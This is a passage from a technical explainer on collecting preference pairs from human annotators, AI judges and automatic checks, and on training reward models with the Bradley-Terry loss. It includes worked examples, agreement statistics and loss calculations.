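| Summarisation | Labellers with researchers | 77 ± 2% |
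| Summarisation | Researchers with each other | 73 ± 4% |
| Summarisation | Labellers with each other, on the training data | 72% |
| Anthropic's assistant | Researchers with crowdworkers | About 63% |

InstructGPT's held-out labellers produced no training data and took no screening test, yet they agreed with each other more often than the screened labellers did. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, the researchers seemed to agree with each other less often than with the labellers, but the margins of error overlap.

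Anthropic's low agreement rate is consistent with its light instructions and its decision not to select for agreement. However, the rate comes from only about 320 comparisons, which the team suspected were unusually hard. Agreement depends heavily on how close the responses are. In the summarisation project, it ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best labellers on the easiest.

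One hard case was a Reddit post by a woman who dreaded shopping for a wedding dress because her mother had left when she was 14 and she was having trouble with her bridal party. One summary covered both problems but claimed that she doubted whether to try on dresses, which she never quite said. The other was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying in front of her future mother-in-law. Four labellers chose the first and three chose the second. The instructions rank essence above accuracy but don't specify how to weigh a gain in one against a loss in the other.

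Some disagreement comes from people missing things. When the researchers discussed comparisons with each other, their agreement rose to about 95%, though part of that rise may come from people deferring to a confident colleague.

### What disagreement means for reward-model accuracy

If people disagree about a pair, no reward model can match all of their choices. If a share $q$ of annotators prefer the more popular response, two annotators picked at random agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. A model does best by picking the popular response, which matches a random annotator's choice with probability $q$.

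If $q$ were the same for every pair, InstructGPT's 72.6% agreement would mean that $q$ is about 0.84, so a perfect model would score 84%. Real pairs vary. At the other extreme, annotators might be unanimous about 45% of pairs and evenly split on the rest. This also gives an agreement rate of about 72.6%, but now even a perfect model gets half of the split pairs wrong and scores only 72.6%. In general, for an average agreement rate $a$,

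$$a \;\le\; \text{best possible accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

This assumes that the test set has one label per pair and that annotators judge independently and are interchangeable.

Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on the choices of four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of labellers they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of labellers in the group left out with 69.6%. A reward model was about as good at predicting a labeller's choice as another labeller would be. By the calculation above, accuracy could improve by anywhere from almost nothing to about 11 percentage points, depending on how many of the pairs were true toss-ups. Either way, an accuracy in the low seventies does not mean that the model is objectively wrong about more than a quarter of pairs.

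A reward model can also be more reliable than the individual annotators who labeled its training pairs, because careless mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of pairs. Anthropic's largest reward model was trained only on crowdworkers' comparisons, but its choices matched the researchers' slightly more often than the crowdworkers' choices did.

Asking several people about the same pair has a similar effect. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority choice of three labellers, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%. They still usually bought one label per comparison, since three labels on one pair cost as much as one label on each of three pairs. OpenAI also collected one label for most InstructGPT comparisons. High agreement does not guarantee good labels, because annotators can all make the same mistake, such as taking copied sentences as a sign of accuracy.

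### HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference

NVIDIA spent more of the budget for its two datasets on repeated labels. For HelpSteer2-Preference, the data company Scale AI gave each task to three to five annotators. Each annotator rated both responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose a preference from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero option, and wrote a justification.

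The team kept the three most similar preferences for each task, averaged them and rounded the result:

- Choices of −3, 1, 2 and 2 become 1, 2 and 2. The average is 1.67, so the second response is "better" by 2 points.
- Choices of −2, −1 and 2 span four points. The team excluded tasks where the span was more than two, which removed 10% of them.
- Choices of −1, −1 and 1 average −0.33, which rounds to zero. This happened in 22% of the remaining tasks, and the team excluded those from training too.

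That left 7,118 pairs. To measure agreement, the team used a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The weighting penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw preferences, 0.843 after the team removed outliers and tasks with wide disagreement, and 0.878 after it removed the zeros. Much of the final figure therefore comes from selecting the annotations that agreed. The filtering leaves cleaner pairs to train on, but agreement among the annotators was only moderate.

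HelpSteer3-Preference used nearly the same rating scale and filtering on far more data. It has 40,476 samples, with responses from 17 language models and judgements from more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions.

| Subset | Samples | Extra requirement for annotators | Vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | None | Scale AI |
| Code | 8,857 | Work experience in software engineering | Scale AI |
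| Multilingual | 8,063 | Fluency in the language | Translated |
| Science, technology, engineering and maths | 4,918 | A degree in a relevant subject | Scale AI |

Annotators could use a search engine to check facts but could not use language models. For code, they also judged whether the program had enough comments and followed the usual style. For other languages, they penalised replies in the wrong language. The team removed any sample that even one annotator marked "neither response is valid". The public release includes pairs with an overall score of zero, but the team did not train on them. Agreement between annotators (kappa) was 0.890 after filtering.

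The strength of the preferences differed by vendor. Scale AI's annotators mostly said "better", while scores from Translated's annotators more often averaged near zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to state stronger preferences, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the responses closer in quality. If the first explanation is right, a "2" means different things from the two vendors, which is a reason to be careful with methods that train on preference strength.

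### What comparisons cost, and whether they are easier than demonstrations

HelpSteer3-Preference used three to five annotators per sample, so its samples alone required roughly 121,000 to 202,000 judgements. Lambert estimates that a serious effort to collect human data costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and thinks it likely that millions are spent on data that is never used in a final model. Vendors often discount the first batches to win customers, but they may serve clients with bigger budgets before newcomers, and their standard contracts often forbid the buyer from releasing the data. Many new teams therefore rely on AI feedback or on someone else's reward model.

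How a team pays annotators also matters. Stiennon and colleagues paid labellers by the hour, regardless of how many comparisons they finished, so nobody earned more by rushing. Anthropic found it easier to encourage careful conversations on Upwork, where it could pay by the hour, but Mechanical Turk workers, who were paid by the task, produced data much faster.

The usual argument for comparisons is that recognising a good answer is far easier than writing one, which Lambert calls one of the core intuitions behind preference data. The argument is convincing as a claim about skill, since plenty of people who could not write a decent sonnet can tell which of two is better. But someone who cannot program will struggle to tell working code from broken code, which is why NVIDIA hired engineers.

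Choosing quickly between two short texts takes less time than writing a third, but a carefully checked comparison may not. The demonstrations for InstructGPT's contractor-written prompts averaged 38 tokens, while a labeller doing a ranking had to read, rate and sort four to nine responses. HelpSteer3's annotators had to write 50 to 250 words explaining each response's helpfulness score, plus a shorter note on their preference, though NVIDIA also wanted those explanations for other purposes.

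A fair test would spend the same number of labeller hours on demonstrations and on comparisons, and see which produced the better model. Stiennon and colleagues considered this but decided that collecting so many high-quality demonstrations would be prohibitively expensive. Their supervised model learned from summaries that Reddit users had already written for free. It did worse than the model trained on comparisons, but this result doesn't show whether paid labellers' time is better spent writing demonstrations or comparing responses.

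## Pairs labelled by models or by automatic checks

Teams can rarely have people compare every pair when they want millions of pairs or a fresh set for every new policy. A language model can judge the responses instead, or a program can check them. Developers can also produce the two responses in a way that determines in advance which one is better.

### Language models as judges

In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) described a large preference dataset labelled entirely by GPT-4. They collected 63,967 prompts from six public datasets and, for each prompt, drew four models at random from a pool of 17. To make the responses more varied, they gave each model an added instruction, such as one about being truthful. GPT-4 then received the prompt with all four responses and scored each response from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. They gave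 GPT-4 a written description of what each score meant and had it justify every score it gave.

Averaging the four scores gives one rating per response, and two responses to the same prompt with different ratings make a pair. For the sky prompt, GPT-4 might give response D (the sky reflects the sea) scores of 5, 1, 3 and 3, and response C (the one about Rayleigh scattering) scores of 2, 5, 5 and 2. C would be preferred, with an average of 3.5 against 3 for D. With less weight on truthfulness and honesty, D would win. Four responses give at most six pairs per prompt, or about 384,000 for the whole dataset. UltraFeedback has 340,025 pairs, presumably because some responses tied.

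The pool contained models of several sizes from the same family, so that similar writing styles would appear in both good and bad responses. Otherwise a reward model could learn to recognise the best family's style instead of judging the answer.

The team also had GPT-4 give each response a single overall score without showing it the other three responses. Reward models trained on either kind of score did about equally well on three sets of human preferences. On a fourth, the model trained on overall scores reached 62.0% accuracy, and the one trained on detailed scores reached 65.2%. This difference may come from splitting quality into four aspects or from showing GPT-4 all the responses side by side, since the experiment changed both at once.

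*Skywork-Reward-V2*, a more recent example, used people to guide the model judges. Human annotators first verified a small set of pairs. They could use search engines and language models, but had to make the final decision themselves. For each new pair, software looked up similar pairs in the verified set and put them in the judge's prompt as worked examples. Several language models then judged the pair, each more than once. The team took each model's most common answer and combined these across models so that no single model's bias would decide the label. Eight rounds of this produced roughly a million pairs, and a later stage without human annotators extended the collection to 26 million.

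Language models can favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. A judge that tends to pick the first response may prefer A to B in one order and B to A in the other. The Skywork team put the two candidates in random order, so that this tendency adds random noise to the labels instead of consistently favouring one source of responses. Asking the judge twice, with the order reversed the second time, takes more compute but reveals when it has no stable preference, because its two answers contradict each other.

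A judge may also favour text that resembles its own. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 was one of the 17 models that wrote responses, so it sometimes scored its own responses. Cui and colleagues warn that language models can be biased towards certain positions, lengths and styles, but they don't measure how much any preference for its own style affected GPT-4's labels.

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), which covers comparisons of multi-step tasks, uses separate sets of models to write the responses and to judge them, so no model grades its own output. A judge could still favour a different model that had learned from similar text. A panel of judges scores each attempt from 1 to 5, and another judge then compares the chosen and rejected attempts directly. The developers keep the pair only if the two verdicts match. Two people who audited a sample agreed closely with each other (kappa between 0.71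 and 0.86). This suggests the pairs have fairly clear answers, but it doesn't measure how well people agree with the model judges.

### Programs that check the answer

GPT-4 was a weaker judge of reasoning. In a sample of coding, maths and logic questions, its verdicts differed from those of Cui and colleagues' annotators, so the team had an expert work out the correct answers. These closely matched the annotators' verdicts. A program can often check answers to questions like these in place of a judge.

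The simplest version uses a prompt with a known answer, such as a maths problem. Developers sample several responses, mark one with the right answer as chosen and pair it with one that got it wrong. They can also use a stated constraint. Lambert gives the example of a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. Developers run the prompt once with the constraint and once without it, and use the two poems as chosen and rejected, respectively. The prompt stored with the pair has to include the constraint, because otherwise nothing in the data would explain why the first poem was preferred. The label also reflects little about the quality of the poems, since a bad poem that meets the constraint is preferred to a good one that doesn't.

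*CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) labelled pairs with unit tests, which run a program on given inputs and compare its output with the expected output. The team started with 24,000 programming problems whose tests had been checked against official solutions. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on these problems with reinforcement learning, rewarding solutions that passed the tests, and saved the eight solutions it wrote per problem. A solution that passed every test could be the chosen response, and one that failed any test could be the rejected response. After discarding the solutions from the first 100 of the 250 training steps, the team had 52,574 pairs.

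A policy in training is a convenient source of responses because its solutions vary in quality as it learns, and training already runs the tests. The pairs also come from the kind of policy whose responses the reward model will later score.

Under this rule, a solution that passes nine tests out of ten counts as a failure. The team also tried accepting solutions that passed more than 70% of the tests. They trained a policy with each version of the reward model, and the strict version scored slightly higher, averaging 38.56% against 37.94% on four coding benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues suggest that nearly correct solutions contain hidden errors and make the labels noisier, but the evidence for this is thin. The looser rule did better on the two sets of competition problems, CodeContests and CodeForces, and its lower average comes mostly from a drop of almost five points on MBPP, a set of basic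 Python tasks.

Weak tests are a more serious problem, because a faulty program that passes them can become the chosen response. To measure the effect, the team built another set of pairs from KodCode, where GPT-4o wrote both the solutions and the tests. Those tests run every branch of the solution but can still miss unusual inputs. Policies trained with the resulting reward model scored lower on all three reported benchmarks, by 0.7 points on LiveCodeBench, 2.6 on CodeContests and 4.4 on CodeForces.

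Some checks give partial credit. Li, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *One Model to Critique Them All*, built pairs for ToolRM, a family of reward models that judge tool calls. In a tool call, a language model names a function for other software to run and fills in its arguments. The team took conversations from seven public datasets, each with a reference answer, and had five models write the next call. If a response makes the wrong number of calls or repeats one, it scores 0. Otherwise its score is

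$$s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{c}\frac{\text{arguments with the same value in } c \text{ and } r_i}{\text{all distinct arguments in } c \text{ or } r_i}$$

where $r_1, \dots, r_N$ are the reference calls and $c$ ranges over the response's calls to the same function as $r_i$. A reference call to a function that the response never uses adds 0 to the sum.

Suppose a user wants a table for two in Oslo on Friday at 19:00. The reference call has four arguments: city, day, time and number of guests.

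- Response 1 gets all four right and scores 1.
- Response 2 books Saturday and scores 0.75.
- Response 3 books Saturday and leaves out the number of guests, so it scores 0.5.

These make three pairs, with score differences of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. In the pair of responses 2 and 3, the chosen response is still wrong, so the CodeScaler rule would exclude that pair.

Li and colleagues dropped conversations in which every response scored 1, because there was nothing to compare, and conversations in which no response scored 1, because the reference answer was probably faulty. They selected 30,000 of the remaining pairs, balancing them across source datasets and across large and small score differences, and favouring tasks with more calls and arguments. Pairs with large differences provide clear cases, and pairs with small differences train the reward model to detect a single wrong argument. When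 they selected pairs at random, accuracy on their tool-call benchmark fell from 71.9% to 67.2%. The random selection also contained simpler tasks, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from no longer balancing the score differences.

The reference answer is the typical weakness here. The check ignores capitalization but otherwise requires identical text, so "NYC" does not match "New York" even if the software would accept both.

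The ToolRM models are generative reward models that compare two responses. An earlier version learned to predict the rule-based score of a single response, but it mostly imitated the distribution of scores in the training data, so the team switched to pairs. They swapped the order of the responses in half of the pairs to reduce position bias.

### Pairs built in a known order

Developers can also arrange for one response to be worse instead of having the pair judged. The obvious way is to take the chosen response from a strong model and the rejected one from a weak model. But the strong model's response will usually also be more fluent and better organised, so a reward model could rank these pairs correctly by rewarding fluency and organisation alone.

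For Nemotron-Cascade, Wang and colleagues did the reverse. Their 82,000 pairs include about 10,000 from HelpSteer2 and 36,000 from HelpSteer3, which by subtraction leaves roughly 36,000 that they generated. In the generated pairs, the bad response comes from the stronger model, DeepSeek-V3-0324, and the good one from the weaker DeepSeek-V3. The difficulty is getting a strong model to write a bad answer that is still well written. One of the team's methods was to give it a slightly different question:

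1. DeepSeek-V3 rewrites the original prompt. The new prompt must be closely related, and a correct answer to it must look as similar as possible to a correct answer to the original without being one.
2. A language model checks whether the two prompts ask the same thing.
3. The stronger model answers the new prompt, and its response becomes the rejected response to the original prompt.
4. The weaker model's answer to the original prompt becomes the chosen response.

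The prompt "Explain to a six-year-old why the sky is blue" might become "Explain to a six-year-old why the sea is blue". The stronger model answers the changed prompt with a charming and accurate explanation of the sea, while the weaker one answers the original with a plain explanation of the sky. Since the better-written response doesn't answer the original prompt, the reward model has to relate each response to that prompt.

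The team also tried asking strong models for subtly wrong answers, but this did not work. With the off-topic prompt, the model can write a good response, which becomes wrong when it is paired with a different question.

This method fails when the chosen response isn't better than the rejected one. If the new prompt is too close to the original, the rejected response may also answer the original well, which is why the second step matters. The weaker model may also get the original question wrong. Even correctly ordered pairs mostly teach relevance, so a reward model that recognises an off-topic answer about the sea may still miss a false claim about the sky. It might also learn to penalise the stronger model's style, since that model's response is always the rejected one. The human-labelled pairs in the mixture should limit this.

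Wang and colleagues found that smaller reward models gave more weight to style than to overall quality, so the problem they were trying to solve is real. But their published comparisons of reward models vary the underlying language model and its size, so they do not isolate the effect of the generated pairs.

CodeScaler tests a similar idea more directly. Zhu and colleagues added pairs in which the rejected response was code written for a different problem, because they worried that a policy might otherwise earn high scores with irrelevant programs. They measured how often the reward model scored a suitable solution above an unsuitable one in a test set that included mismatched code. Augmenting about 30% of the training samples this way raised that rate from 91.1% to 99.0%, and augmenting 50% brought no further gain. The task was easier than NVIDIA's because the team picked the other problem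 at random instead of looking for a close match.

### How AI labels compare with human labels

The figures below show how often different judges agreed with people.

| Judge | Compared with | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | One annotator, ties allowed | 59.7% |
| GPT-4 | Majority of three annotators, ties allowed | 68.6% |
| Annotators | Each other, ties allowed | 54.7–58.1% |
| GPT-4o | Human preferences in the PPE benchmark | 67.7% |
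| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Human preferences in the PPE benchmark | 67.3% |

The first three rows come from Cui and colleagues' study of 400 pairs, only a quarter of which came from UltraFeedback itself. Random guessing would give 33%. GPT-4 agreed with individual annotators slightly more often than they agreed with each other, so its labels were about as good as one more person's. The last two rows come from the 2025 Skywork-Reward-V2 evaluation. An 8-billion-parameter reward model from that project reached 70.6% on the same benchmark, so a small model trained on carefully labelled pairs can match people's choices better than a large general-purpose judge does.

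How developers prompt the judge also affects how well it agrees with human labels. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) reports that, on 1,000 examples each from datasets of summaries, helpfulness and harmlessness, scoring each response separately and comparing the scores matched human labels better than asking the judge to choose between the two responses. The Skywork team also considered separate scoring more effective, but used direct comparisons because its human and AI annotators could not share one scoring standard.

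AI judges also pick a winner in some comparisons that people consider ties. In a small test in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), a majority of four AI judges favoured the trained policy over the original model in 63.3% of comparisons and the original in 13.3%. A majority of non-expert human annotators favoured the trained policy in 50.7% and the original in 8.7%. Both groups favoured the trained policy overall, but a dataset labelled by the models would contain more pairs with a clear winner than the human judgements support.

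An AI judge can have high average agreement with people and still be consistently biased. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines the labels as biased whenever $\tilde{g} \neq g$, where, for a given prompt and two responses, $g$ is the probability that a person prefers the first response and $\tilde{g}$ is the probability that the AI judge does. Suppose 70% of people prefer a short answer to a padded one, but the judge picks the short answer only half the time. Collecting a million AI labels would give a very precise but wrong estimate of 50%, and developers would need some human labels to discover the error.

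The strongest argument for AI labels is scale. Teams have to book human annotators weeks ahead, while a language model can label responses from the latest policy as soon as they exist. But the Skywork team thought it too expensive to run judges over tens of millions of pairs, so it kept the existing label wherever its reward model was already confident. Automatic checks cost little to run, but someone has to supply the tests or reference answers first.

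The results for finished models are encouraging but don't show which labels are better. Cui and colleagues trained a reward model on UltraFeedback mixed with human-labelled datasets and used it for reinforcement learning. The policy's average win rate rose from 52.9% to 69.7%. GPT-4 both labelled UltraFeedback and judged this evaluation, so some of the gain could reflect its own preferences. On a subset of 266 comparisons, human annotators gave the policy a similar average win rate to GPT-4's (64.3% against 67.3%), but the two differed widely on some benchmarks. On one, humans gave the policy a win rate of 68.1% and GPT-4 gave it 57.1%; on another, the figures were 46.3% and 61.0%.

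For code, there is a good case for using tests to label pairs. Zhu and colleagues started from a Skywork-Reward-V2 model and trained it further on their test-labelled pairs. Policies trained with the new reward model scored 4 to 10 points higher on each of four benchmarks than policies trained with the original, with the same safeguards against broken code. The new reward model also produced a better policy than using the test results directly as the reward, with an average of 38.56% against 37.01%.

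A fair comparison of human and AI labelling would have people and models label the same pairs, then train the same policy on each set of labels. Cui and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI feedback did better than human feedback on some tasks, but the Skywork team reports that human annotation was important to its results, even though people verified only a small part of the data. That favours having models label most pairs, while people label the difficult and ambiguous ones and check the models' judgments.

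*RightDiff* (2026) used a large language model to evaluate about 109,000 existing pairs, some of them human-labelled, and kept only those where the model agreed with the original label. This removes some human mistakes, but also pairs where the person was right and the model was wrong. Lambert notes that the developers of the latest commercial models have not made public how they divide the work between people and AI judges.

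## How a reward model is trained on chosen and rejected responses

Training works the same way whether a person, a language model or a program labelled the pairs. It turns thousands or millions of them into one function that can score any response. The standard method uses a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for analysing paired comparisons.

### From win probabilities to a loss function

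The Bradley-Terry model gives every item $i$ a positive strength $p_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

An item of strength 3 therefore beats an item of strength 1 in three comparisons out of four. A neural network can output negative numbers as well as positive ones, so researchers write the strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$, where the score $r_i$ can be any number. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$ gives

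$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The difference between the scores is the logarithm of the odds. A difference of 0 means an even chance, 1.1 means odds of about 3 to 1, and 2.2 about 9 to 1.

In a reward model, a network with weights $\theta$ computes the score $r_\theta(x, y)$ of response $y$ to prompt $x$. Training looks for the weights that make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible. If the labels are independent, their joint probability is the product of the probabilities of the individual pairs. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns it into a loss to minimise. For a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, the average loss over the dataset $D$ is

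$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_c, y_r) \sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big)\big]$$

Some papers write the loss for one pair in the equivalent form $\log(1 + e^{r_\theta(x, y_r) - r_\theta(x, y_c)})$. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that maximising the average probability would be a different objective from maximising the average log-probability. Suppose a model gives the correct outcome a probability of 0.99 in one pair and 0.01 in another. Its average probability is 0.5, the same as that of a model that gives 0.5 both times, but its average loss is 2.31, compared with 0.69 for the other model, because the logarithm penalises confident mistakes heavily.

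*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. The book treats the Bradley-Terry model as a local approximation to a complicated feedback process, useful because it leads to a simple loss. One of the model's strong assumptions is that odds multiply, so if A beats B at 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, A must beat C at 6 to 1. Real annotators may not follow this rule. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists related weaknesses: people's preferences can be circular, a response gets the same score whatever the alternative was, and a single number has to cover safety, accuracy and helpfulness.

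When annotators disagree about a pair, the loss cannot reach zero. If 70% of them prefer A to B, the average loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85, and it is still 0.61 there. But most datasets have only one label per pair. With a single label, the loss keeps falling as the chosen response's score rises relative to the rejected one's, even if a larger group of annotators would have disagreed.

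### A language model with a single output

For each token it reads, a language model computes a list of numbers called a hidden state. Its output layer converts the hidden state into one number for every token in the vocabulary. To build a reward model, developers replace that layer with a single linear unit, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. The rest of the network usually comes from the SFT checkpoint, while the new unit starts with random weights.

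The reward model computes the score from the hidden state at the last token. Because the model processes text from left to right, only that hidden state reflects the whole prompt and response.

In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt OpenAI's summarisation project with open models and documented the details that are easy to get wrong. They ended every response with an end-of-text token and took the reward model's score at that token. Software adds padding tokens to shorter training examples to equalise lengths, so the researchers' code finds the end-of-text token by locating the first padding token and stepping back by one.

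Only the output at the final token is a usable score, because the loss trains only that output. For one summary, their 1-billion-parameter reward model gave a score of 0.65 at the end-of-text token, but −4.87 at the first token and −1.83 two tokens before the end. The team found that the values at other positions were almost always negative, in every summary and with every reward model.

One training step has the following order:

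1. Software takes a batch of prompts, joins each prompt to its responses, adds the end-of-text token and pads the texts to equal length.
2. The network processes each text and outputs a score at the end-of-text token.
3. For each pair, the software subtracts the rejected response's score from the chosen one's and computes the loss. It then averages the losses over the batch.
4. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for this purpose, works out how a small change in each weight would change the average loss.
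5. The optimiser moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. This normally includes the weights of the original language model as well as those of the new unit.

The next step uses a new batch. All the responses already exist, so reward model training doesn't generate any text, whereas the reinforcement learning stage does.

### The four sky responses

Suppose that partway through training, the reward model scores the four explanations of the blue sky at 1.2 for A, 0.7 for B, 0.1 for C and −0.4 for D. The order matches the labeller's ranking, so the model ranks all six pairs correctly, but the loss is still above zero.

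| Pair (chosen first) | Score difference | Predicted chance of the chosen response winning | Loss | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.5 | 62% | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| A, C | 1.1 | 75% | 0.287 | 0.250 |
| A, D | 1.6 | 83% | 0.184 | 0.168 |
| B, C | 0.6 | 65% | 0.437 | 0.354 |
| B, D | 1.1 | 75% | 0.287 | 0.250 |
| C, D | 0.5 | 62% | 0.474 | 0.378 |

The mean loss is 0.357. If all four scores were equal, it would be 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2.

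The last column shows how strongly each pair changes the scores. Writing $\Delta$ for the score difference, the derivatives of the loss for one pair are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r_c} = -\big(1 - \sigma(\Delta)\big), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r_r} = 1 - \sigma(\Delta)$$

Training therefore raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected one's by the same amount, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the rejected response being preferred. The pushes from the six pairs partly cancel. B's pair with A pushes its score down by 0.378, while its pairs with C and D push it up by 0.354 and 0.250, for a net push of 0.226 upwards. A gets the largest push up, D the largest push down, and C a small push down. The optimiser can change these scores only through the network's weights, which all prompts share, so a step on the sky prompt also shifts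 the scores of answers to other prompts, such as ones about tax returns.

A pair has a much larger effect when the model scores it in the wrong order. If the model had scored D at 1.2 and A at −0.4, the difference would be −1.6, the loss 1.784 and the gradient 0.832, about five times as large as with the scores in the right order. By the formula, the gradient is 0.5 for equal scores and approaches 1 as the model becomes more confident in the wrong order, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) isn't quite right that gradients are largest when the two responses have similar scores.

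This concentrates training on the pairs that the model gets wrong, which is usually desirable, but it also gives more weight to mislabelled pairs. If a labeller clicks on D by accident, the label contradicts a well-trained reward model, and its gradient will be about five times that of the correct label. Labelling errors therefore have a disproportionate influence late in training.

### The arbitrary zero point

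Only differences between scores enter the loss. Adding any amount $b(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone changes nothing:

$$\big(r_c + b(x)\big) - \big(r_r + b(x)\big) = r_c - r_r$$

Adding 5 to the score of every sky response gives 6.2, 5.7, 5.1 and 4.6, and every entry in the table above stays the same. Doubling the scores, however, doubles the differences between them and makes all the predictions more confident.

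The amount added can also vary from prompt to prompt, because no pair compares responses to different prompts. An explanation of the sky that scores 6.2 is therefore not necessarily better than a tax answer that scores 2.0. The tax answer might be the best anyone could write, but to a prompt for which the network happens to produce low scores.

Before reinforcement learning, developers often shift the reward model's scores so that a chosen set of human-written responses averages 0. Ouyang and colleagues did this with their demonstrations, and Stiennon and colleagues did it with reference summaries. A positive score then means roughly that a response beats the average human one. The shift doesn't alter which policy is best, since every response's score changes by the same amount. It removes an arbitrary offset that PPO's value function, a second network that predicts how much reward to expect,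 would otherwise have to learn.

Shifting every score by a single constant leaves the differences between prompts in place, but some newer reinforcement learning methods remove those too. In one experiment, *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts their mean score from each score and divides by their standard deviation. With the four sky responses, the rewards become 1.32, 0.50, −0.50 and −1.32, and adding 5 points to every score would not change them.

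### Keeping the pairs from one ranking together

At first, the InstructGPT team shuffled the pairs from its rankings into one dataset, treating them as unrelated even though many shared a response. The reward model overfitted in a single pass, fitting the training pairs while its predictions on new pairs got worse. Each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so the model trained on it eight times in one pass.

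In the sky example, the model might train on A beating B in one batch, A beating C a hundred batches later, and A beating D later still. The first update already starts to raise A's score. Later updates can raise it further by fitting details found only in that text, such as the phrase "rainbow hiding in it", which don't help the model score other explanations.

Ouyang and colleagues solved this by treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single element of a batch. For a prompt with $K$ ranked responses, the loss is

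$$\mathcal{L}_x(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{(c,\,r)} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big)$$

where the sum runs over all the pairs. The optimiser then makes one update that takes every comparison of A into account at once. Accuracy and loss on held-out comparisons improved considerably. Training also became cheaper, because the network processes each of the nine responses once instead of eight times. A batch contained 64 prompts and up to 2,304 comparisons.

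Dividing by the number of pairs gives every prompt the same total weight. Without this step, a prompt with nine responses would count six times as much as one with four, because it yields 36 pairs instead of six. However, the division also makes each pair from the longer ranking count for less, even though the labeller did more work to produce that ranking.

Another solution is to avoid the overlap. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (September 2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias sampled 600 responses to each prompt and split them into 300 pairs with no response in common. They still kept all the pairs from a prompt in the same update. This is practical when a model supplies both the responses and the labels, but it wastes much of what a human labeller learns by reading several responses together.

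### Why one pass is usual

Even with the pairs grouped by prompt, training InstructGPT's reward model for a second or third epoch, or pass through the data, quickly worsened its loss on held-out data. Changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference. Lambert says that reward models are most commonly trained for a single epoch to avoid overfitting.

The loss on a pair with only one label never reaches zero, so on a second pass over the data the network can still lower it by widening the score difference. The easiest way to do that may be to memorise the pair. Memorising is harmful when labels are noisy, and InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. Wrongly labelled pairs also produce the largest gradients once the model has learned the general pattern.

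Some researchers train for more than one epoch. For WorldPM, Wang and colleagues used a single epoch on 15 million pairs, but at least two when they fine-tuned reward models on smaller datasets of about 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 pairs. They then kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out data from the same source. One epoch is a sensible default, and testing on held-out data shows whether more epochs would help with a particular dataset.

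### Margins for strong preferences

The standard loss treats "slightly better" and "much better" alike. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin $m$ that was larger for stronger preferences:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r - m)$$

The rewards for sky responses A and D differ by 1.6. If the labeller called A "much better" and this corresponds to a margin of 3, the loss rises from 0.184 to 1.620 and the gradient from 0.168 to 0.802. The model then has to separate the two rewards much further before the gradient becomes small. Lambert reports that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the improvement shrank with scale.

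In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues introduced an alternative that puts the strength of the preference outside the logarithm:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}} = -m \log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$$

With $m$ equal to 1, 2 or 3, this has the same effect as including a "better" pair twice and a "much better" pair three times. For A and D, the loss becomes 0.552 and the gradient 0.504. A strong preference gets more weight, but the scores don't have to differ by a fixed amount. This seems safer than using a margin, because one annotator's "much better" may be another's "better", and with a margin that difference directly changes how far apart the scores should be.

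### Ties

In the Bradley-Terry model, two responses can have equal scores, but every comparison has a winner. The standard loss therefore has no term for the label "equally good", and teams often discard ties before training.

If a team wants to keep its ties, it can count each one as half a win for either side:

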